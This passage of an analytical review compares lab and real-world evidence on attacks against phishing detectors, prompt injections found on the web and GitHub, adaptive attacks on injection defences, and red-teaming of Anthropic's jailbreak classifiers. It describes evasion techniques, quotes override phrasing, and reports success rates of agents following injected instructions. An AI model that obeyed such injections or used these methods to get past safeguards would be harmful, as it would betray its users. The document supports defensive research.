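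Cooperation mattered more for the defence. An outsider could have invented it but could not have deployed it in Gmail, and would not know that Gmail had changed its model. The researchers released the defence code, so others can train a scrambled model with their own key, but not on Google's training data. They kept the attack code private and offered universities access on request. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 20% figure on the model Gmail runs. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) introduces a new public model for more than 200 file types but does not mention attacks on it.

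This kind of access also affects which results become public. The Gmail team approved the paper, which appeared after the fix was in place. A company has less reason to approve a study of a weakness it cannot fix, so published tests like this one probably make live systems look easier to fix than they are.

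## Phishing pages that evade detectors, and the people who see them

The tests on cars and on Gmail used attacks that researchers built themselves. Phishing researchers have also collected pages made by criminals, and shown altered pages to the kind of people such pages are meant to fool.

A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website to collect passwords or card numbers. Many newer detectors take a screenshot of the page, find the logo and compare it with a list of logos from companies that phishers often imitate. If the logo matches PayPal's but the web address doesn't belong to PayPal, the detector reports the page. If the logo matches nothing on the list, the detector lets the page through, to avoid false alarms about every company that isn't listed. A phisher therefore wants a logo that gets past the detector but that people still recognise.

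### One hundred pages from a working detector

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples made by criminals. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The search returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then turned to a security company whose detector uses several image classifiers to score how likely a page is to be phishing. The detector classifies most pages automatically and sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

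In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers went through the screenshots of these pages looking for possible adversarial examples, and stopped when they had found 100. They had reviewed about 4,600 pages by then, so the full set probably contained about 200. The detector gave uncertain results for the other pages they reviewed because those pages looked unlike anything in its training data, for instance when a company had a new logo.

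The 100 pages used simple tricks, sometimes several at once. The company's name appeared in an altered style on 25 pages, the logo was blurry on 23, and 20 used cropping. The company's name was missing from 16 pages and the logo from 13. Phishers have used blurring and stretching against text-recognition software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues call the tactics "unlikely to result from gradient computations", which most white-box attacks rely on, and accept that only the attackers could confirm it. The paper's title states without qualification that real attackers don't compute gradients.

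The sample would probably miss the gradient attacks that work best. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar detector at a security company, called Sigma in the paper. The detector blocks pages with a high score, allows pages with a low score, and sends only those in between to analysts. An attack that worked very well would push a page's score into the low range, so the attacks that reach analysts are those that only partly succeeded.

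Choosing the 100 pages by eye adds to the problem, because people are bad at spotting changes meant to be invisible. There is also an error in the other direction. A blurry logo may just be a poor copy, so some of these phishers may not have been trying to evade anything. Draganovic and colleagues refer to more than 9,000 "evasions" in that month, but the original paper reports only that the detector was unsure about the pages.

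The sample is good evidence that simple tricks can confuse a commercial detector, but much weaker evidence about how many phishers use research methods. It covers only one company, one month and the 40 domains that phishers imitated most.

### What skilled attackers did in a competition

Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2021 competition that gave contestants 42 days to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with all 70 combinations of page and detector. The organisers ranked them by how many queries they sent to the detectors: 320, 343, 608 and 9,982.

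Researchers often use the number of queries to measure the effort behind an attack, but here it was a poor measure of working time. The winners used the fewest queries, but they were a team of two and made their last submission on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team probably automated its queries, so its attack may have needed the least human effort of all.

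The winners had planned to copy the detectors and attack the copies, a standard research method. They dropped the plan because copying takes many queries, and instead relied on their knowledge of HTML, the code that web pages are written in. The competition shows that experts can beat detectors without using gradients, but its scoring rule favored that approach.

Phishers also get less feedback than the contestants, who could see each detector's score. To test a page against the company's detector, a phisher would have to subscribe to its product, open the page and wait to see whether the company blocked it.

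### Which altered pages people notice

A phishing page that evades the detector must still fool the person who sees it. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such pages do so with 470 people in the United States. Two groups of 235 each rated 15 pages, seven of them legitimate. For the first group, the other eight were ordinary phishing pages. For the second, they were four phishing pages that the researchers had altered and four real evasive pages from the 100 screenshots that Apruzzese and colleagues had published.

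To make the altered pages, the researchers trained their own detector, which caught 98% of phishing pages, and kept only alterations that got past it.

| Phishing page shown | Share of ratings that recognised it |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| Altered: random typos | 85% |
| Altered: password visible as the user types | 56% |
| Altered: row of small images at the bottom | 53% |
| Altered: new background image | 50% |
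| Real evasive page | 63% |

People noticed the typos but mostly missed the much larger visual changes. Yuan and colleagues could classify 89 comments on the pages with a new background, and only three of these mentioned the background. Statistical tests showed that people recognised the pages with typos and the real evasive pages more often than unaltered ones, but showed no clear difference for the other three alterations.

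An attack that alerts the victim can still be worthwhile for the phisher, depending on how good the detector is. The chance that a page succeeds is roughly

chance of success = chance of passing the detector × chance that the person is fooled

Typos cut the share of people fooled by a phishing page from 49% to 15%, so they help the attacker only if they more than triple the page's chance of getting past the detector. If the detector catches 98% of ordinary phishing pages, a page with typos has to get through 6.5% of the time to fool more people than an unaltered page. If the detector already misses 40%, typos cannot help, because even a page that always got through would fool fewer people overall. In a laboratory test that counts only detector evasions, the typos would look like a success in both cases.

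The 63% for real evasive pages is harder to interpret, because some of the 12-point difference may have nothing to do with the tricks that confused the detector. The two groups were probably comparable, since they recognised legitimate pages about equally well (86% and 88%). But the real evasive pages imitated only eight of the study's 15 brands, and the ordinary phishing pages came from a collection released in 2018. The people who rated the evasive pages had also seen pages full of typos, which may have made them more suspicious of everything else.

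Participants knew the study was about phishing, which probably made them more alert than usual. They also saw screenshots without web addresses, which removed a clue that some people use.

Draganovic and colleagues avoided the warning by advertising a survey about "website content perception". They showed 126 volunteers 18 real phishing pages that had confused Sigma's detector, along with two legitimate pages. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each page was a webpage of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five about 4.5. A crude imitation of Netflix near the end scored about 3.

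These ratings probably overstate how convincing evasive pages are. Most of the hundreds of pages that Sigma supplied were poorly made, but the researchers deliberately included convincing ones. Somebody who recognised the Netflix logo might also agree with the statement without considering whether the page was genuine. The study had no ordinary phishing pages for comparison, so it cannot show whether evading the detector made a page more or less believable.

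Everyone saw the pages in the same order, with the most convincing first. Agreement fell towards the end, which could be because the pages became less convincing or because people became suspicious. Both studies found that people who often visited a brand's website, or said they knew the brand, were slightly worse at spotting imitations of it.

### Seven detectors on 451,514 phishing sites

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested how well published detectors work on real phishing pages. They collected sites reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, between July 2021 and July 2023. They gave seven detectors the same information about brands and ran them on up to 451,514 of these sites. The detectors performed 20.7% worse than they had on the curated datasets in their original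 papers.

Much of this drop did not require an attack. Phishpedia, a detector that matches logos, caught 74% of the phishing pages that imitated brands on its list, and 88% after the researchers added newer versions of the logos. When they included brands not on the list, the figure fell to 70%. Companies redesign their logos and phishers imitate new companies, so a detector can get worse even if nobody is trying to evade it.

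Detection rates also mean little without false-alarm rates. The detector PhishZoo caught 78% of the phishing pages but flagged 94% of legitimate ones. PhishIntention, which also checks whether a page asks for login details, flagged none of 2,500 legitimate screenshots but caught only about half of the phishing pages. The legitimate screenshots came from just 100 websites, so PhishIntention's true false-alarm rate could still be a few per cent, which would be a serious nuisance in a browser.

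The sites are real, but the percentages do not show what share of phishing attempts each detector would stop. Ji and colleagues kept at most 1,000 from each group of lookalike pages so that a few large campaigns would not dominate. This cap makes sense for comparing detectors, but it gives rare designs more weight than they have in real traffic. The detectors were also research models, so the drop does not apply directly to commercial products.

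The researchers then examined 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. Among the pages that Phishpedia missed, 19% had an outdated logo, 16% had a changed logo background, 9% had no logo, and 26% had a logo that closely resembled the real one. Across the four detectors that use logos, the share of missed pages with a close resemblance ranged from 24% to 65%.

This analysis partly makes up for a gap in the sample of 100 pages, because it includes pages that a detector missed completely as well as pages it was unsure about. Most of Phishpedia's failures still have simple explanations. The close lookalikes are the interesting failures, because hidden changes to the pixels would also produce close lookalikes.

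Phishpedia reports a match when two logos have a similarity of at least 0.83. Of 206 lookalikes it missed, 190 scored between 0.6 and 0.83. Ji and colleagues see this as a possible hint that attackers are learning to stay below the threshold.

This is weak evidence because every missed logo scores below the threshold by definition, and a close copy will naturally score fairly high. Finding more pages just below 0.83 than just above it would be stronger evidence. Even then, it is unclear why a criminal would tune a page to fool Phishpedia instead of a product that protects potential victims.

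### Attacks on detectors reported as robust

The original papers on Phishpedia and PhishIntention reported that attacks on their models succeeded about 0% of the time. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors*, Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) attacked the same kinds of model and succeeded between 84.1% and 95.6% of the time.

The earlier result depended on a defence that rounds the numbers passing between a network's layers. Rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can no longer use it to find which pixels to change. But the network is still sensitive to small changes. Roh and colleagues ignored the rounding when they calculated the gradient, then used the resulting attack on the model with the rounding in place. Other researchers had warned about defences of this kind in 2018.

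They attacked three models inside the detectors:

- The model that finds logos, buttons and forms found nothing at all in 95.6% of the altered screenshots.
- The model that matches logos with brands missed 87.9% of the altered pages.
- The model that recognises login pages failed on 84.1%.

Roh and colleagues identify two other common mistakes. Earlier researchers used weak attacks, including one they implemented incorrectly. They also tested individual models without checking whether an attack got past the whole detector.

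Roh and colleagues also attacked the whole of DynaPhish, a newer detector that builds on Phishpedia and PhishIntention. Hiding every object on the page cut the share of phishing pages it caught from 76% to 3% in one sample. A different attack, which left the logo detectable but tried to fool the later models in the pipeline, cut the share from 78% to 33% in another sample. Covering a random part of the logo with white, which requires no knowledge of the detector, had a much smaller effect, reducing the share from 79% to 71% on average.

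These are still laboratory results. Roh and colleagues knew the models' internals and worked with saved copies of phishing pages, because the originals had gone offline. They left out some of DynaPhish's checks and did not test a commercial detector. People may be able to see some of their alterations. They suggest that a phisher could show the pattern briefly and remove it after the detector takes its screenshot, but did not test whether anyone would notice.

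They also found that slightly blurring each logo raised the share of attacked logos that the detector caught from 1.5% to 72.9%. But the attacks in this test had not been adapted to the blurring, so the 72.9% may be too optimistic for the same reason as the results that Roh and colleagues set out to correct.

### Why laboratory figures can be wrong in both directions

Lab tests can overstate a detector's safety by using old pages or weak attacks. They can also overstate an attack's danger by giving the attacker inside knowledge, counting pages that would have evaded the detector anyway, or ignoring how victims respond to the page.

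The attack on DynaPhish's later models shows how much the last two matter. It got 67% of phishing pages through, compared with 22% without an attack. If people fall for 49% of the pages they see, as they did for unaltered pages in the 2024 user study, the attack raises the phisher's overall success from 11% to 33%. If the alteration alerted people as much as typos do, they would fall for only 15% of the altered pages, and overall success would be 10%, slightly lower than with no attack.

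This calculation is only an illustration because it combines different pages and detectors, but it shows that a very effective attack on a detector can be useless to a criminal. It also suggests why phishers might not bother with gradient-based attacks. If about a fifth of ordinary pages already get through, making more pages may be cheaper than making each one harder to detect. That could change if detectors improved, especially since crude tricks such as covering part of a logo gained so little in these tests.

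### Attacking the screenshot instead of the model

*I can't recognize (yet)*, a 2026 EuroS&P paper by Yuan, Rado and colleagues, describes a way to evade phishing detectors without using gradients. Some published detectors take a screenshot about two seconds after opening a page. A phisher can add a few lines of code that make the logo appear gradually, so that the screenshot captures only part of it.

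The researchers tested this on 24 phishing pages that PhishIntention normally caught. When the screenshot showed a quarter of the logo or less, PhishIntention and Phishpedia caught none of them. PhishLLM, a newer detector that uses a language model, missed about 70%. VisualPhishNet, which compares whole pages, did no worse when the logo was missing, but changes to the background affected it.

These rates assume that the detector takes its screenshot at the right moment for the attacker. A detector could wait longer, but this would slow the search for new phishing sites, and the phisher could respond by lengthening the delay. The 24 pages were also a small and selective sample. The researchers started with 991 recent phishing pages. PhishIntention caught only 125 of them before any alteration, mostly because the others imitated brands that were not on its list or used designs that were too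 new.

Yuan, Rado and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on visual phishing detectors and found none that had tested this kind of attack. Earlier robustness tests started from a complete screenshot, so they could not reveal a weakness in how the detector captures the screenshot. Researchers who had worked with a security company told the team that the company has similar problems in practice, though slow pages could cause these without any attacker.

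The team also showed videos of the slow-loading pages to 247 people, after warning them that phishing sites may tamper with loading. Participants said they would trust the page, at least somewhat, in 72% of cases. This probably overestimates how many people the attack would fool, because the team asked participants to imagine visiting the page of a "well-known website", which implies that the page is genuine. This part of the study also included no pages that loaded at normal speed, so it cannot show how much the delay reduced trust.

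### How to find out whether phishers use research methods

The evidence so far favours Apruzzese and colleagues' view that most phishers use simple methods. It does not rule out a minority who compute gradients, and analysts would be least likely to see those attackers' pages.

The screenshots that Ji and colleagues released, including the 6,000 that detectors missed, would allow a better test. Researchers could blur the logos slightly and run the detectors again. Blurring restored most of the matches that Roh and colleagues' attack had broken, but it should do little for a logo that is outdated or missing. If blurring restored matches for many more of the missed lookalikes than for ordinary logos with similar scores, this would suggest that phishers had altered the pixels deliberately.

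A phisher who tuned a page to one company's private detector might leave no such trace in tests on research models. Only the company could look for those pages, by sending its analysts a random sample of pages its detector had confidently allowed.

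## Prompt injections found on the public web

Outsiders can find prompt injections on web pages more easily than phishing pages tuned to a private detector, because whoever writes an injection has to publish it where AI systems will read it. In 2026 three teams searched large public archives for injections, and two of them replayed what they found to language models. Most of the injections were crude, and the models seldom followed them, although laboratory researchers had reported attack success rates above 90% only months earlier.

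### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. That half covers 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Running a machine-learning detector on so many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for 3,963 phrases, which they compiled by collecting known wordings such as "ignore previous instructions" and swapping in synonyms. They also queried Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers, to reach pages that Common Crawl might miss.

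The search produced 31,206 matches. Many came from tutorials, code samples and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the matches by hand, in groups with the same wording and position on the page. They kept a match if the text worked as an instruction to an AI system and was not just a quotation or an explanation. This left 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages.

Common Crawl supplied 12,075 of the injections, on 285 hosts. That is about one host in 87,000 and eight pages per million. The rest came from targeted searches for injections, so they can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

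To measure copying, the researchers grouped injections that used mostly the same words. They found 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of the injections. The most common one, with 3,504 copies, tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers. Four of the ten most common templates each came from a single host, so a few sites have a large effect on these totals. Another appeared on 1,018 hosts, almost always once per host, which could be the work of one operator or a copied server setting. Probably far fewer than 15,387 people decided to write an injection.

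The researchers also sorted the injections by aim. Some had more than one, so the rows overlap.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems | 8,894 | 1,864 | Print "cabbage" five million times |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this song |
| Detect bots | 3,096 | 245 | Start any job application with "I AM A BOT" |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
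| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Review this Excel tutorial favourably |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Email your access keys to this address |

Laboratory studies of prompt injection usually concern attackers who want to steal data or misuse somebody's account. Such attempts were very rare on the web. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites, and most seem to have been aimed at the automated programs that collect web content. A site owner who wants to keep those programs away has less reason than a thief to keep improving the injection.

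### Replaying the injections to 13 models

To test whether these texts work, Khodayari and colleagues sampled 100 distinct injections, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages. Every model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read each answer to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction.

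| Page format | Model followed the injection | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the code of the page | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The smallest models did worst, following 8% of the injections on plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that page structure helps a model notice that the text is hidden. Plain text removes those clues, so the injection looks like ordinary content.

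Errors complicate this explanation because HTML and full responses were too long for some models, which failed before they could follow any injected instructions. Leaving out the failed trials raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to 1.4%, still well below 3.9%. But long pages caused the most errors in the small models, which were also the easiest to fool, so the real difference may be smaller. The snapshots are better evidence because they caused few errors.

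Some formats may also have left out the injection entirely. Just over half of the 15,387 injections were in response headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers do not display. Of the four formats, only the full response includes headers. If many of the 100 injections were in headers, the rates for the other formats understate how often a model follows an injection it receives.

These percentages don't measure the share of injections on the web that work, because the sample contained 100 different texts and each counted once, however many pages it appeared on. The models' only task was to write a summary. Following an injection could mean answering in German, and the trials can't show whether an agent with access to email would have sent anything. In six trials a model flagged the injection and followed it anyway, so a warning in the output does not prove that the attack failed.

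### Google's repeated scans

Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, and published the results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. Its researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, had Google's Gemini model judge whether the text was out of place on the page, and then reviewed the results by hand. As in the other study, many of the first matches were harmless, mostly research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

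The genuine injections included pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and others contained commands to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google considered the deletion commands unlikely to succeed.

Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts. If the counts were small, such as a rise from 25 to 33, the increase could easily be chance. A change in which sites the archive covered could also have contributed.

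Google saw few advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers were not yet using that research at scale. This is reasonable evidence about copied prompts, because a search for known wording should find many of them, but it is weaker evidence about skilled attackers in general, who have good reason to avoid well-known phrases. The same problem affects Khodayari and colleagues' finding that 99% of injections are instructions for the model to abandon its task, because their phrase list contained many versions of that instruction.

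### Hidden text on GitHub

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub for hidden text instead of particular phrases. Programmers use GitHub to share code, report bugs and propose changes, and many projects use AI agents to sort the reports and review the proposals. Anyone with an account can write to those agents, and can hide the message in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display but an agent normally receives.

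The researchers first tried a phrase search on one month of GitHub text. After some filtering, it gave 123 candidates, of which 116 were false positives. They then extracted the hidden text from 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments. Two language models screened it, and a further check removed text that GitHub had copied from a project's own templates. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand and confirmed 2,281 messages to AI agents.

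Two thirds of these (1,519) were messages from projects to their own agents. In one project, an agent posts a hidden note to claim a task so that other agents won't take it. Another 374 messages steered what an agent writes, for instance by asking it to review code in Japanese, and 345 restricted agents or asked them to identify themselves. Only 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items.

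It is often impossible to tell an attack from a legitimate instruction by wording alone. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent should act on that sentence if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions, but not if the user asked for a summary. Language models were also poor at making this distinction on GitHub, where the human reviewers confirmed 32 of the 1,019 items that the screening models had labelled as attacks.

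The 43 attacks were more carefully targeted than most injections on the web. Twenty-four addressed a particular agent that the project was running, and nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up in the project's files. One bug report sent to Google's Gemini CLI project hid an instruction to copy an access token to a place where a later step might leak it. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use for tests.

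Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, each set up as the targeted agent with simulated tools. Four models never followed the injected instructions. The fifth, OpenAI's small and fast GPT-5.6 Luna, followed them at least partly in eight cases, or 19%. After the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model followed the instructions. They tested each attack only once per model, and eleven of the attacks came from a single account, so 19% is a rough figure. The result still matters because projects have good reason to choose a cheap model for an agent that reads every new bug report.

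### Adaptive attackers in the laboratory

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how well 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections hold up to a determined attacker. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The main automated attacks try a text on the defended model, score the result, revise the text and try again. With this feedback and plenty of computing power, the attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

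One of the defences, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Another, Spotlighting, uses special markers to show the model which text to trust. Fixed test attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In a competition with over 500 participants, people collectively broke every scenario in a comparison where the automated search broke 69% of them.

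One successful injection stated that company policy required the assistant to log a calendar change by deleting a certain file. It contained no instruction to ignore anything, so a search for the usual injection phrases could easily miss it.

Newer models resist older attacks much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks people wrote for an earlier public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind researchers therefore built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes and can make up to 320 attempts in each scenario. Each attack tried to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session.

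Kurakin and colleagues tested seven models. Against the most robust, Gemini 4 Argon, the attacker succeeded in 13% of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% with the full number of attempts. The attacker also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When they ran it on the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash against the same target, it succeeded in at most about 1% of scenarios within 150 attempts. A low success rate may therefore only mean that the attacker was weak.

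The 34% rate was measured with the defences that Google puts around its models switched off, so it is not the rate for a Google product. In a separate test on an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, with those defences on, a modest version of the attack still succeeded in six of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

Some defences hold up against adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an adaptive attack that needs few resources and tests it on five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks. It worked against all but Progent, which restricts what an agent can do with its tools instead of relying on the model to detect an injection. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an adaptive attack on Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard one. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, so a stronger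 search might succeed more often.

### Why the two kinds of result can both be right

The web scans and the laboratory tests cover different attackers. The scans show which injections people have published, and the replays show how often those injections work as written. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues estimated how often an attack works after someone has revised it to get past a particular defence. They deliberately did not measure the effort this takes, and they accept that detectors can still stop some unsophisticated attacks.

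If a small share of real attackers adapt, the overall rate in the field is a mixture:

overall success rate = share of adaptive attacks × their success rate + share of simple attacks × their success rate

Suppose one injection in 1,000 comes from an adaptive attacker and works 90% of the time, while the others work 1% of the time. The overall success rate is then 1.09%, compared with 1% if there were no adaptive attackers. A random sample of 100 injections would contain no adaptive ones about nine times out of ten. A defence can therefore fail against nearly all adaptive attackers even if few injections succeed in a replay.

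The product's owner needs both figures. The replay rate better indicates the risk an agent faces on ordinary web pages today. The adaptive rate matters more when the agent guards something worth stealing, because attackers then have a reason to put effort into adapting their attacks.

It is unclear how long most attackers will stay unsophisticated. Someone who posts an injection on a web page usually can't see how a stranger's agent responds, so it is difficult to revise. But attackers can often buy access to the same product and practise on it, and on GitHub they can read how a project has set up its agent. Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest that better models will also make it easier to automate revising injections. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated for similar reasons.

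### What web scans miss

Common Crawl does not include email, private documents or most social media. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied one kind of private document, analysing about 200,000 résumés collected by the recruitment company hireEZ. About 1% contained a hidden injection, more than a thousand times the rate per page in Common Crawl. The comparison is rough because the detection methods differed, but a higher rate would make sense, since job applicants have an obvious motive and can guess that software will read their résumés. More than 90% of these injections contained no explicit instruction, so a search for commands would have missed most of them.

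Microsoft reported another route, in which a link opens an AI assistant with a prefilled instruction to remember a recommendation for later conversations. The user only has to click the link, and the route does not depend on an agent finding a web page.

Scans can also miss targeted attacks, because a site can show an injection only to visitors it identifies as AI agents and give Common Crawl a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that their search could miss injections that are disguised, written in languages other than English, or placed inside images.

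Counting pages also gives little idea of how many agents visit them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found, in which attackers raised their pages in search results so that agents were more likely to read them. One of the pages posed as software documentation to run a payment scam. A page like that could do more damage than thousands of obscure ones containing prompts for random numbers. Security companies can sometimes find such cases in their own monitoring data. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found a page this way that was designed to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

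The biggest gap is that an archive cannot show whether any deployed agent read an injection and acted on it. Incident databases contain only the cases that somebody noticed and reported. Nakibly and Babo saw one real agent follow hidden text. The text was in a project called Fleet, whose template for proposed changes asks AI agents to state which tool and model they are. The agent had done so in the proposal that the researchers examined. Because the request was reasonable and came from the project itself, the agent's compliance does not show that it would have obeyed an attacker.

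Some website owners may already have better data on whether agents obey injections. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections, on 18 hosts, designed to expose AI agents that follow them. One contains an instruction to request a special address on a server and include the agent's model name and the sum of two numbers. An ordinary crawler would not do the addition, so a correct request in the server's log would be good evidence that an agent had obeyed.

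To turn such requests into a success rate, the owner would also need to know how many agents read the page and ignored the instruction. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes test websites that could help. Their pages change from visit to visit and include a form for the agent to submit, which lets the researchers confirm that it used the live page and not a stored copy. Adding a harmless injection to such a site would show how often agents that completed the form also obeyed the hidden instruction. Agents might be more careful with a request to send money or reveal a password, which researchers could test safely only with their own agents and accounts.

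## A jailbreak safeguard tested by attackers and on live traffic

A company that runs a language model can record every exchange with its users, including successful attacks, although it may not recognise them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published results from tests by attackers and from live traffic for a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers. These are models that screen what users send and what Claude writes, and block material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called the "constitution".

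### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. Participants received ten questions that the system was meant to block and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions of this kind. An answer counted if a grading program found that it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

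Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

One reported jailbreak seemed to work, but the researchers traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. They didn't count it against the classifiers. Excluding it is fair in a test of classifiers, but a user would still have received the text, and such failures count as real vulnerabilities under Anthropic's later policy.

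The prototype was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that used less compute and had a different constitution. It blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%, but the bounty participants never attacked it. The paper's abstract gives the hours of red teaming and the 0.38 points a few lines apart, so readers could easily attribute both to one system. The 0.38-point increase was measured on only 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals.

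### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web announcement of the research, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak and another used one that was borderline universal. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

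Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the 339 as people who had already got past the classifiers on the first question, so four out of 339 is not the success rate among everyone who tried. The four winners each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50.

The software developer Simon Willison had objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, since a method that works on only some of the questions also exposes a worrying gap. Anthropic focuses on them because a would-be weapon maker without expertise needs reliable help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, and finding a new jailbreak for each question would slow that person down a great deal. But the two winners who used separate jailbreaks still got detailed answers to all eight questions, and a count of universal jailbreaks leaves them out.

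Red-teamers also attacked a version of the two-classifier design that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet and refused only 0.073% of production traffic. After an average of 27 hours of work, they found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every target question in at least half the normal detail. The prototype's clean record therefore did not hold for a version that customers could use. Anthropic had warned of this in its safeguards report, because the classifiers it deploys are smaller than those in the early tests and are meant to raise fewer false alarms.

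### A month of shadow deployment

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system with two stages. The first is a probe, a calculation that takes very little compute and uses numbers Claude already produces as it reads and writes. The probe scores every exchange. When the score is high, a second classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

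From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the researchers ran this system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, so its decisions did not affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system marked 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

Shadow deployment is a good way to measure how often a classifier would refuse harmless requests. Real users send odd requests that no test set contains, and a bad classifier inconveniences nobody during the trial. But shadow deployment can't show how people respond to a refusal. A chemistry student might rephrase the question or give up, and an attacker might try another method.

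The 0.05% includes all refusals, correct or wrongful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, presents it as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the refused queries were harmless. If attacks are rare, most were probably harmless. The figure is best read as an upper limit on wrongful refusals in that month's traffic.

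The refusal rate for some users can also be much higher than the average. If 1% of requests concerned biology and all the refusals were among them, the system would refuse 5% of biology requests. Sharma and colleagues had already found that refusals rose more on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

The same summary describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which compares it with the 0.38 points from the 5,000 conversations. The drop is about 32% from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design on production traffic.

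The reported compute overhead of 3.5% is relative to the older classifiers, meaning the new system needs 3.5% as much computing as they did. Anthropic estimates that the new system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

### What the red-teamers found

Cunningham and colleagues count a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. They divide the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries the red-teamers sent.

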